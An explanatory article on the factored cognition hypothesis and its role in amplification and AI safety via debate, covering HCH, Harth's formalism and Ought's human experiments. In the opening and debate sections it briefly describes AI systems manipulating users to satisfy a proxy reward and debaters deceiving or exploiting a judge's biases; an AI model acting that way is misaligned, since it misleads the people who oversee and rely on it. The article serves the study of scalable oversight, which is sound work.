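# The Factored Cognition Hypothesis as a Premise of AI Safety via Debate

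## What factored cognition, amplification and debate are

Factored cognition means doing or checking a piece of thinking by splitting it into small, mostly independent parts, each of which a person can handle with little context. The factored cognition hypothesis is that every question of the relevant kind can be split this way. Amplification and debate, two proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, require some version of the hypothesis to be true.

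### The supervision problem

Developers train AI systems by rewarding some outputs and rejecting others, so they need a way to tell good outputs from bad. Sometimes a program can do this, by scoring a game of Go or running tests on code, and sometimes a person can do it by looking at the result. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes other tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do such work or take in enough of it to judge it. Developers could eventually judge an economic policy by how the economy grows, but a system learns very slowly from feedback that takes years. They therefore often settle for a quick proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a system that pursues the proxy hard enough may learn to manipulate the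 users.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday example, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent has to make many decisions with several plausible options and follow rules that aren't in its instructions, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished project very difficult to judge directly.

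The volume of AI-written code adds to the difficulty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that human code review had become the constraint on development inside Anthropic by June 2026.

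Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it as the question of whether a bounded overseer can evaluate and steer a more capable system "using substantially fewer resources". Amplification and debate are two possible solutions, but both are still research proposals. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

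### A hundred copies of yourself

The thought experiment behind factored cognition comes from *Factored Cognition*, a project description by the non-profit research organisation Ought. It is about which questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You could look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations, but you could not learn an unfamiliar branch of physics well enough to describe a field theory in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken.

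Now suppose you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself during those 15 minutes. The copies are as capable and motivated as you are, and each has 15 minutes by its own clock, but they run so fast that you see their answers at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of yourself. Your 100 copies contribute 25 hours of work. If each copy can call on 100 copies of its own, the second layer has 10,000 members and contributes 2,500 hours, and a third layer would contribute 250,000. Nobody in the tree works longer than 15 minutes. The research question is what such a tree could do, and which tasks it could not do with any number of layers.

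An early and very strong version of the hypothesis at Ought was that any cognitive task splits recursively into self-contained, interpretable sub-tasks that a person can do in ten minutes. "Recursively" means that whoever receives a sub-task that is still too big splits it again. "Interpretable" means that a person can read the sub-task and understand what to do. Researchers have since given weaker and more formal versions, which the next section describes.

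The requirement that each task be self-contained is demanding. A worker in the tree sees only one sub-question, the material that comes with it, and the answers to any further sub-questions they ask. They don't know the overall problem and remember nothing from earlier tasks. All the understanding in the tree must therefore be written down in pieces small enough for a person to absorb in minutes.

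Ordinary teams do not work like this. An engineer on a bridge project may be responsible only for the drainage, but has years of training, has worked with the drawings for months, and can ask colleagues why the deck slopes the way it does. A colleague can ask this engineer "Is the drain on sheet 14 big enough?" without explaining further. To make the question self-contained, someone would have to recognise that the answer depends on the sheet, the expected flow of water and the rule for sizing drains, and then attach all three.

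Large documents raise the same difficulty. Christiano and colleagues discuss questions about a hundred-page design document, which no worker could read in the time available. They hope that people can split a question into pieces without seeing the whole document, with each piece depending on a smaller part of it, until the pieces depend on isolated facts.

### Amplification

Nobody could run such a tree for real, because the number of workers multiplies with every layer. Amplification is a way of training an AI system to imitate the tree one layer at a time. In the version that Christiano and colleagues describe, four processes run side by side:

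1. A person receives a question and asks the current AI assistant a sub-question that would help. After a fixed number of sub-questions and answers, the person answers the original question. The developers keep the whole record.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the person's part, which is choosing sub-questions and combining the answers. This saves the person's time.
3. The imitator, together with copies of the assistant, answers a large number of new questions.
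4. The assistant trains on those questions and answers.

At the start, the assistant answers at random and the person does all the work. The assistant then learns to answer the simple questions that the person can answer unaided. The person can now answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simpler ones for the assistant, which learns those harder answers too. If all goes well, the assistant ends up giving roughly the answers that an exponentially large team of copies of the person would have given. The trained assistant need not break questions up itself, and may have learned heuristics that treat a question as a whole. The hypothesis is therefore about where the training signal comes from and leaves open how the trained system thinks.

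The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the assistant does better than one copy alone. The margin can be small, since ten copies that together perform 10% better than one still provide something to learn from.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks. One was to work out where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. For this task, the splitting procedure broke 2*k* repetitions into *k* repetitions followed by *k* more. The system learned all five tasks from between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting procedure, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written algorithm did the splitting in place of a person, so, as the researchers acknowledged, the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

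### HCH

Amplification approximates an ideal called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Paul Christiano first described it in January 2016 and reposted the description on the forum LessWrong as *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). In his description, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered this as the best way he then knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely.

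Readers of the post asked where the recursion stops. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, it never stops and nobody does any work. A commenter, Vaniver, suggested the natural fix, which is for Hugh to answer the questions he can and split the rest into smaller ones. This is factored cognition again, and it works only if splitting the questions does make them smaller. If it doesn't, paulfchristiano conceded, the definition does not pick out a single HCH.

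Another commenter, cousin_it, asked what a limited tree could achieve, with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking each, or about 1.1 billion days of work in total. paulfchristiano guessed that it could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could also pass around references to large pieces of material, and added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is not enough even to get fluent with calculus. They disagreed about whether a billion separate days of work, linked only by written questions and answers, can replace a few years of study by one person.

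### Debate

Amplification builds an answer up from its parts, which is factored generation. Debate starts from a finished answer and checks it in parts, which is factored evaluation. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, define it as a game:

1. Two AI systems, the debaters, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
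4. A human judge, who knows less than they do, reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true things.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as possible.

The debaters can be two copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as Go programs have done. After training, users can ask for an answer and skip the debate. Developers can also use the judge's verdict as a reward for a stronger model's answer, which is the use that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines.

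Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge has heard nothing about beaches, jet lag or the weather in Alaska, and in principle doesn't need to, because a strong player trying to win would have raised a better objection to Bali if one existed. A single line of argument between well-matched opponents is therefore evidence about the whole tree of arguments they could have had.

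This reasoning depends on what the researchers call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Much depends on the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a follow-up article about the human side of debate, conjectures that debate improves the judge's reasoning if the judge's ability is above some threshold, and that below it the debaters win by exploiting the judge's biases.

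### A set of accounts

Checking a company's accounts is a best case for debate. Suppose the company's total is the sum of subtotals from 4 divisions, each with 10 departments of 25 entries, for 1,000 entries in all. Alice states a total, and Bob says it is wrong. The judge has no time to add up all the entries.

The judge asks Alice for the 4 divisional subtotals and checks that they add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the 4 must be false, and Bob names one. Alice gives the 10 departmental figures behind it, the judge adds them up, and Bob names one of those. Alice then gives the 25 entries behind that figure. The judge adds these up too, Bob picks one, and the judge compares it with the receipt. In total, the judge reads 4 + 10 + 25 = 39 figures and one receipt. If Alice was honest throughout, the receipt matches and Bob loses.

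The total and everything beneath it form a claim tree, which consists of a claim, the sub-claims that support it, their sub-claims, and so on. Each split is a decomposition, a set of sub-claims that together settle the claim above. The entries are the leaves, the statements that the judge checks without splitting them further. The larger the tree, the more reading the judge avoids. If ten such companies belonged to a group, the group's accounts would have 10,000 entries, but the judge would read only 49 figures.

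To handle the same accounts by amplification, one worker would ask four others for the divisional subtotals, each of those four would ask ten more, and the 40 workers at the bottom would add up 25 entries each. None of the 45 workers handles more than 25 numbers, but together they read every entry. In the debate, nobody on the judge's side does this. Bob must have done it, or at least know where the false entry is.

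Irving and colleagues describe a similar example, a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some large number. Alice gives the count for the whole range and for its lower half, Bob says which half is wrong, and they keep halving until a single number remains. For a range of a million, that takes about 20 rounds. The judge only adds, subtracts and tests one number for primality.

### A research plan

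The question at the top of the tree could instead be whether a research plan is promising. Some subquestions are easy to identify, such as whether the problem matters, whether other people have tried the approach, whether the method could detect the effect, and whether this group can carry out the plan. It is much less clear what would replace addition as the way to combine the answers. A mediocre method may be worth funding if the problem is important enough, and a small doubt about the method may be enough to reject a plan that otherwise looks good. It is also unclear what would replace the receipt.

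Christiano and colleagues sketched a tree for the question of which of two public transit designs is better. Some of its lower branches look like accounting, such as measuring current use, comparing average speeds and finding what comparable projects cost, but others involve identifying the system's social consequences or deciding how to trade immediate costs against distant ones. Combining the answers requires value judgements, which the researchers hoped the assistant would learn along the way. Irving and colleagues wrote that zooming in on a single consideration in a debate works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but that they did not know whether it gives the right outcome in general.

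Eight years later, Geoffrey Irving returned to the problem with colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026). They count judging whether research directions are worth pursuing among the "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect some of the sub-questions to stay fuzzy too. For instance, experts may disagree about how much evidence a given experiment provides about a given conclusion. The answers are also probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways, so ten papers resting on one mistaken assumption can all fail at once. They argue that splitting would still be useful if each part were easier to judge correctly than the whole, but say it is an open question how far that is true of the research they have in mind.

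## Where debate depends on questions being decomposable

When Alice and Bob dispute a company's accounts, a false total always rests on a false subtotal, and the dispute always ends at an entry that the judge can compare with a receipt. Most questions are not already broken down this way. The case for debate assumes that the debaters can break them into smaller claims, so that a false answer always rests on a false smaller claim and the dispute always ends at a claim the judge can check.

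### Why honesty should win

Suppose that Alice answers a question and Bob may challenge the answer. If Alice's answer is false, the argument runs as follows:

1. Alice supports the answer with a few sub-claims, and also claims that together they imply it.
2. At least one of these claims is false, because true claims and a valid inference cannot lead to a false answer.
3. Bob finds a false claim and points to it.
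4. Alice has to support that claim with smaller ones, and Bob again points to a false one. The dispute narrows with every round.
5. Before the debate runs out of time, it reaches a statement that the judge can check without further argument. *This step assumes that the claim tree ends in leaves that this judge can check.*
6. The judge finds the statement false, and Alice loses.

If Alice's answer is true, the argument continues:

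7. Alice supports it with true sub-claims that imply it, and can do the same for whichever claim Bob challenges. *This step assumes that a decomposition exists, at every level of the tree.*
8. Whatever Bob challenges, the dispute ends at a true statement, and the judge verifies it. *This step again assumes leaves that this judge can check.*
9. Alice wins. Since true answers win and false ones lose, training the debaters to win also trains them to be honest.

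The assumption in step 5 is unnecessary if the judge rules against Alice whenever the debate ends at a statement the judge can't verify. False answers would then lose even if the claims behind them never became simple. But a true answer with no suitable tree would also lose, so this rule makes steps 7 and 8 more important.

Step 3 instead requires that Bob be able to find the error. In *Writeup*, an account of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues call it a "key requirement" that the honest debater can focus on the flawed part of a dishonest argument, and that the verdict then depends on that part. Barnes said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the debaters have the whole tree "in their heads" and follow one path down to something a human can check. The judge can learn about the rest of the tree from that path only because Bob chose it to expose a flaw. If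 one of the company's 1,000 entries were false and Bob picked an entry at random, the judge would catch the error in about one debate in 1,000.

### What the 2018 paper says about the premise

Irving and colleagues stated decomposability as an assumption of amplification but did not list it among the conditions for debate. They added that the two methods rest on similar assumptions about people, but for debate they expressed the assumption only as their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

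"AI Safety via Debate" states much of what is required for one path through the tree of arguments to settle a question. In its example about choosing a vacation, the debate continues until it reaches a statement the human can judge correctly. The judge's confidence is not a reliable sign of this, because the judge may feel sure about Bali before hearing about the passport problem. The debate instead ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. One path can be enough because a debater wins by exposing a single flaw in the opponent's argument, whatever other good points the opponent has made. The judge has to follow this rule even when one of those points is more emotionally convincing than the flaw.

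The researchers worried that judges might fail at the leaves, the small claims where a debate ends. They imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about one small inference. That inference may still be full of unfamiliar words. For example, the debaters may agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the free functor must then be unique. The researchers expected this example to make readers uneasy. They asked whether people are any good at checking statements that contain words they don't understand, and whether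 a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. They wrote that whether humans are good enough judges was an empirical question.

They also worried about arguments that depend on concepts nobody can formalise, or on a method of reasoning that the judge has no grounds to trust. They noted that debates have to converge. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end of the debate, the method isn't working, and experimenters can detect this by asking the judge's opinion during the debate.

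"AI Safety via Debate" says less about whether a true answer can be broken into a tree of arguments at all. Irving and colleagues wrote that long arguments are usually long only because they cover many branches. Debaters can turn an argument that seems to be one long sequence into a shallow tree by halving it repeatedly, as in the debate about prime numbers. They made this precise for computations. Halfway through a weather simulation, for example, the atmosphere has a definite state that a debater can write down. It is much less clear what the halfway point of an argument about economic policy would be. In the main theorem, the designer also chooses a judge to suit the problem, whereas a real debate has to work with the judges available.

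A reader can therefore find the premise in the paper, but has to assemble it from several parts. Later work was more direct. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, compared factored cognition with the way a debate narrows to a claim that is easy to verify. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described the original hope that debate could reward the correct answer as long as a human can understand each step of some argument for it, even if the whole argument is far too large for anyone to read.

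### Harth's formalism

Harth (2020), in *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, introduced a series of forum posts that put the premise into mathematical form. Rafael Harth had just finished a master's degree and wanted to complement Ought's experiments with theory. The formalism has four parts:

- A *statement* is anything that a particular judge would regard as a claim.
- The *difficulty* of a statement *s*, written *d*(*s*), is a positive number for how hard it is for this judge to verify that *s* is true. A statement can be easy to understand and still very difficult to verify. The scale is arbitrary, so the most difficult statement that the judge can handle has difficulty 1.
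- An *explanation* of a statement is a list of other statements, the last of which is that the earlier ones imply it.
- A *debate tree* has the answer at the top and an explanation beneath every statement that the first debater is prepared to explain further. It contains that debater's planned reply to every possible challenge.

A physics question that Barnes and colleagues used in their debates makes a good example. An ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in a glass of water. Does the water level fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts? It stays the same, and one explanation consists of these statements:

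- (a) A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water.
- (b) The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing.
- (c) The ice melts into the same weight of water.
- (d) Statements (a), (b) and (c) imply that the level stays the same.

A judge with a kitchen scale can verify (c) by weighing a closed jar of ice before and after it melts. Statement (a) may be too difficult for someone who has never studied physics, in which case it needs its own explanation. Statement (d) has a difficulty too, and an opponent can challenge it in the same way.

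Harth then defined an idealised debate between two debaters of unlimited ability. The first gives an answer and an explanation. In each round, the second points to one statement in the latest explanation, and the first either explains that statement or ends the debate. The first must end the debate after finitely many rounds. The judge then tries to verify the last statement, and the first debater wins if the judge succeeds, while the second wins if the judge is unsure.

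The second debater will steer towards the most difficult statement in the tree, so an honest first debater should choose the tree whose most difficult endpoint is as easy as possible. Write *d*(*p*) for the difficulty of the statement at the end of a path *p*. The factored cognition hypothesis for debate is that, for every question of the relevant kind, the correct answer has debate trees *T* such that

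min over *T* of ( max over paths *p* in *T* of *d*(*p*) ) ≤ 1.

In words, every question has a tree for the correct answer whose leaves the judge can all verify.

The same condition can also be defined from the bottom up, starting with the statements that the judge can verify directly. The next step adds every statement with an explanation made up entirely of those, the step after adds every statement with an explanation made up of the enlarged set, and so on. Harth proved that the idealised debate can handle exactly the questions whose answers enter the set at some stage. The proof goes layer by layer. If every statement in an explanation has a suitable tree, joining the trees under the statement they explain gives a suitable tree one level deeper. Conversely, removing the top of a suitable tree leaves suitable trees for the statements below.

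The theorem follows closely from the definitions, but it shows that what ideal debaters can establish depends only on what someone could explain step by step to this judge. With real debaters, the first may miss the best explanation, so that a true answer loses, and the second may fail to challenge the most doubtful statement.

The hypothesis also concerns only true answers. False answers lose only if the judge never accepts a false statement that looks easy to verify. Harth therefore regarded the hypothesis as necessary for debate but perhaps not sufficient.

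### Why HCH needs more

For HCH, Harth's hypothesis is that the tree of people returns the correct answer to every question of the relevant kind. The hypothesis depends on who the people are, how long each one works and what messages they can send. It is a stronger requirement than the one for debate, because the people in the tree start without the answer and have to find the decomposition themselves, while in a debate the debaters can supply the decomposition.

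Harth's example is the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The key step is showing that you can construct a prime outside any finite set of primes from the primes in that set. A person with school mathematics can follow this step once they see it, but many people who didn't know the proof would never think to ask whether this is possible. A debater who knows the proof can show the judge that step at once.

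Harth also gave an artificial case in which an answer has a great many possible explanations, only one of them is easy, and a worker can try 100 at random. If there are a million explanations, the worker has one chance in 10,000 of trying the easy one. The debate hypothesis holds for this question, since a suitable explanation exists, but the worker will almost certainly fail.

The implication roughly holds in the other direction. If HCH solves a problem, its questions and answers form a tree of explanations, though probably a larger and clumsier one than a good debater would present. Harth described ideal debate as HCH with an oracle that provides the decompositions, and concluded that no single factored cognition hypothesis serves both methods.

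The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah drew the same distinction in a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by Abram Demski. In Shah's strong version, a person can either answer any question directly or split it into subquestions and combine the answers correctly. In his weak version, a suitable tree of subquestions exists, and a person can verify each leaf and each step up from the sub-answers. It also requires that the person never accept a wrong answer when the sub-answers are right, which covers part of what Harth's hypothesis leaves open. HCH and amplification need the strong version. Debate needs only the weak version and debaters capable enough to find the tree, so it relies less on human ability and more on the AI systems.

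Shah added that the weak version might imply the strong one, because people in a large enough tree could search through all possible decompositions. Whether such a search counts depends on how much computation the tree is allowed to use. In Harth's artificial case, a tree of workers who divided up the million explanations would find the easy one.

### Four questions in one

Calling a question "decomposable" can mean that a decomposition exists, that someone can find it, that the judge can check its leaves, or that the judge can tell that the leaves support the conclusion. Debate goes wrong in different ways depending on which of these is false.

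If no suitable decomposition exists, an honest debater cannot lead the judge to the true answer. The simplest case is a coin that the judge never sees. Irving and colleagues pointed out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether it landed heads or tails. The best result is for the debaters to admit that they can't settle the question. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward this admission, but only if the debater can defend it against an opponent, since otherwise claiming ignorance would be a safe answer to every question. If the judge picks a winner anyway, the verdict depends on which answer sounds better, so the training rewards persuasion.

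A decomposition can exist without anyone being able to find it. Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the odd behaviour of a slinky, the toy spring. Videos showed beyond doubt what the slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation of why, though there is presumably one in terms of ordinary mechanics. Debate is less useful when the debaters can't find the decomposition that supports a true answer. The honest debater also has to find the error in a false argument. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues were using, the judge assumed an argument was correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so debate could reward the wrong answer if the honest debater missed the flaw.

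Checking the leaves depends on the judge's abilities, but it doesn't always require expertise in the subject. Harth split a proof from linear algebra into seven claims, one of which was that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾. Anyone who remembers school algebra can verify this by multiplying out the bracket, without knowing what the proof is about. Two of the other claims involve concepts from linear algebra, so a debate about those would have to continue until it reached something simpler. If it never does, a judge who rejects whatever they can't check will reject true answers, while a more lenient judge may accept false ones. Irving and colleagues considered it acceptable to reject true answers if the debaters openly admit the failure, but thought that successful lies "could be disastrous". Prejudice can also lead a judge to the wrong answer, since people tend to judge an argument by whether they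 already believe its conclusion.

Finally, a judge may verify every leaf and still be misled about what the leaves show. Suppose a debater claims that the water level falls when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts, because the bubble takes up space below the waterline, the air escapes when the ice melts, and escaped air no longer displaces water. All three reasons can be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the bubble also makes the cube float higher, and the cube never displaces more than its own weight of water. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest arguments often combined true claims with a misleading breakdown of the problem in this way. An opponent who may dispute only the individual claims can't expose the error.

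Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding to every round the question of which answer is better, given the claims made so far. The honest debater can then argue about that question. Harth's rule that every explanation must include a statement about what implies what has the same purpose. In both cases, the inference becomes another branch of the tree and must end in leaves that the judge can check.

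In the accounts example, checking that the supporting points establish the claim is trivial, because the judge only has to add. In a formal proof, this checking ends at rules of logic. But explaining why "these four considerations make the research plan promising" would take further considerations and a further claim that those are enough, and these claims may not get easier to judge. For arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They said this would need experiments, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

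### Could debate do without the premise?

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski tried to justify debate without relying on factored cognition. He assumed that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it that the judge would accept, and that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own. The judge evaluates each new contribution on its merits and does not have to trust a large tree after seeing one path through it.

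In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat the donuts. The second concedes. A debater gains one point for an objection that seems decisive and loses two when the opponent seems to have defeated its argument, so it loses more points than it gains by making a dishonest objection that the opponent can expose.

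Shah at first replied that Demski's assumption implies the weak version of factored cognition, but later conceded that it doesn't seem to. So debate may have some value even for questions that don't decompose, though the value is more limited. On Demski's account, the later rounds keep the judge from being fooled by an answer the judge could in principle evaluate, but they may not help the judge evaluate answers whose full justification is too large to take in. Demski also acknowledged that honesty might not be the only stable outcome. If the debaters can always find some objection that fools the judge for a moment, dishonest play may be just as stable.

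### Sub-problems in ordinary thinking

Harth argued that splitting up problems is a normal part of thinking. Most people asked to multiply 12 by 17 in their heads can't see the answer at once, so they think of a simpler problem, such as 10 × 17. They can then add 2 × 17 to get 170 + 34 = 204. Someone choosing a present for a friend does something similar by asking what the friend's hobbies are, or what the friend has complained about lately. Harth suggested that it would be hard to find a case of someone thinking about something for a while without producing sub-problems.

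Harth's examples suggest that decomposition is not foreign to human thought and can work outside arithmetic and logic. But they come from introspection and involve one person who remembers everything that came before. A question about a friend, such as "What has she complained about lately?", is useful to someone who knows her but not to a stranger with 15 minutes. People also cannot observe how they take the smallest steps, such as getting from 10 × 17 to 170, and an expert's smallest steps may be ones that a judge cannot take.

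The sub-problems that lead someone to a conclusion do not necessarily make a good argument for it. Barnes and Christiano noted that an expert's real reasons for believing something can have a very different structure from any argument a layperson could follow. Harth took ordinary thinking as a reason for pessimism about HCH, because people often discover the next good question only by answering earlier ones, and workers with little time have few chances to do that. Debaters can begin with the best decomposition, so Harth was more hopeful about debate and put the chance that its idealised version works at about 60%.

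## Ought's experiments with people, 2018 to 2020

Harth's examples of splitting up a problem involve one person who remembers all the earlier steps. In 2018 and 2019, Ought studied a harder case, in which each participant sees only a piece of the work and has minutes or seconds to work on it. The experiments involved no AI systems. Amplification and debate would both train AI systems on what people do in small steps, so the researchers wanted to know whether people's small steps can be combined into correct answers.

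### Reading questions in 90-second steps

The first experiments used Mosaic, a web app for splitting questions recursively. A participant opens a workspace containing one question and either answers it or asks sub-questions. Each sub-question gets its own workspace, which another participant opens. Ought had planned for a human manager to assign the work, but this was harder than expected, so the developers automated it. Participants return to a question only when its sub-questions have answers. Each workspace has a time budget, and participants can give some of their time to sub-questions.

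In late 2018, the researchers held seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, the participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace. The sessions took about 50 hours of participants' time in total, including discussions of strategy.

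For example, suppose a story describes a woman's visit to her childhood home, and the question is what she feels towards her brother. Someone working alone reads the story once and answers. In a tree, the first participant might ask which paragraphs mention the brother and what the woman does in each. Another participant, asked "What does she do in the fourth paragraph?", may reply that she washes the dishes and goes to bed early. This is accurate, but it leaves out that she washes every plate except his, because the participant had no way of knowing that this detail mattered.

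Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours in Mosaic, so splitting up the work made it at least six times slower. The sessions lasted only an hour, so the participants finished just a few of the questions they started. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of the questions with more time.

Amplification would save much of this time, because the trained assistant would answer each sub-question immediately and nobody would have to wait for a whole tree. To get a similar effect without AI, the researchers introduced "oracles", participants who know all the background and have unlimited time. An oracle directly answers the sub-questions that seem least informative about whether splitting works, and leaves the rest to the other participants. This shortens experiments, but the researchers have to decide in advance which branches are uninformative, and the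 experiment can't show whether people would have failed at one of them.

The sessions also led to changes in the rules. The 90-second limit made people split up the work, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. The researchers became more optimistic about limiting how much text each participant can read and write, for example to 400 characters. They also found that participants needed shared norms, such as whether someone who can't make good use of the remaining time budget should use it up anyway or return it, since the choice affects everyone else in the tree.

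Ought hesitated to draw conclusions, but its impression was that factored cognition "seems neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The researchers were confident that participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably. However, progress so far had taken repeated practice with one type of question, and they suspected that they had not yet reached the hardest part of the problem. One person can also answer SAT questions unaided, unlike the questions for which researchers proposed amplification.

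### Programming in ten-minute turns

Mosaic's participants had to split questions into a tree. In a second experiment, Relay, Ben Goldhaber wanted to see how people would divide work if nobody told them how. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper.

From September to November 2018, volunteers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. An easy one is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of two or more positive integers. The first volunteer had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code. Then a new volunteer continued from the notes and code for another ten minutes, and so on until someone computed the right answer, which the website confirms automatically.

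The players made 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved 4. Ought first reported that 98 people had signed up and spent about 47 hours on the problems, and later gave the figures as 103 people and 48 hours.

The researchers estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem. The teams spent an average of about 70 minutes on each problem and solved a tenth of them, which suggests that the relay was much less efficient than working alone. But fifteen of the problems had at most four turns, or 40 minutes, so many people working alone might not have finished those either. Some players could not have solved the problems alone, however long they had. The researchers did not run a solo group for comparison, and concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient.

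The results varied a lot between problems. Three players in a row solved a problem called Prize Strings in at most half an hour, well within the range for one person. Players made 13 attempts at another, A Scoop of Blancmange, and came within about 0.00000001 of the right answer without getting it.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a problem about pandigital step numbers. These numbers contain every digit from 0 to 9, and their neighbouring digits differ by one. The program had to keep track of which digits a number already contained, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing, and no player corrected it. The players made substantial progress on other parts of the problem, but this bug probably contributed to their failure.

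Finding a bug is difficult to turn into a self-contained task. One participant recalled a problem about prime numbers where the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do in ten minutes without knowing what the test is for. But the participant pointed out that a player often has to understand both the problem and the program to find a bug. An honest debater also has to find the faulty step, but can study the whole program first, whereas each Relay player had ten minutes to understand a program they had never seen.

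The same participant remembered opening some problems to find ten pages of notes on what others had tried and no clear next step. Reading the notes sometimes took the entire turn. The participant compared this to returning to one's own project after a long break without having kept good notes.

To deal with this, players marked the parts of their notes that others could skip, wrote tests for parts of the program, and kept lists of tasks that were ready for someone to do. In at least one document, players proposed that some people spend their turns only on organising information. But most players first had to learn, usually over several attempts, to prepare the next person's turn instead of making as much progress as possible in their own.

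The alignment researcher John Wentworth later cited Relay as evidence against factored cognition, but Goldhaber thought the experiment supported few conclusions about it. The teams may have failed because of the problems, the mix of players or the software. Relay also differs from the trees that amplification requires, because its players knew the overall problem and could read everything their predecessors had written. They also worked one after another, so an early mistake affected everyone who came later.

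### From producing answers to checking them

In March 2019, Ought switched from factored generation, which produces answers in pieces, to factored evaluation, which checks them in pieces. For example, the task would change from answering "What are all of the nouns in this sentence?" to deciding whether "dog" or "cat" is a better answer to that question.

The researchers had learned that factored generation requires extremely large trees for any interesting task. They could replace most of a tree with oracles and test only the most difficult branches, but they would have to choose those branches. The strictest test would leave the choice to an adversary who wins by finding a branch where splitting the task fails. The experiment would then have experts who know the answers and an adversary looking for the weakest point, which is already close to both factored evaluation and debate.

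They had other reasons too. If experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce their ability from ten-minute pieces of work. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one. People can check a completed Sudoku even if they could not have solved it.

The last reason is that factored evaluation can provide the reward for training an AI system. Factored generation gives the system examples of good behaviour to imitate, but if it can't imitate them exactly, developers still need a way to decide which imperfect imitation is better. Factored evaluation does this by comparing answers directly.

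### Music reviews and a malicious expert

Andreas Stuhlmüller, the organisation's founder and president, explained factored evaluation in a talk in June 2019. His example used a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. Two experts disagree about whether, according to the article, the project could have worked. One says it couldn't, because of fundamental problems, and the other says it could have if military commanders hadn't opposed it. Both answers sound plausible to a judge who hasn't read the article.

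The judge therefore asks for the best argument and hears that the television programme *MythBusters* proved that people can build a boat out of pykrete. The next question is how strong this argument is. One expert says that other claims in the article refute it, so the questions that follow are about what the article reports about the programme. Eventually, a judge only has to compare two short answers, each with a quotation. One quotation is about pykrete being bulletproof. The other shows that the presenters built a small boat but doubted that the material would work for an aircraft carrier. The second clearly answers the question better, which counts against the argument from the boat.

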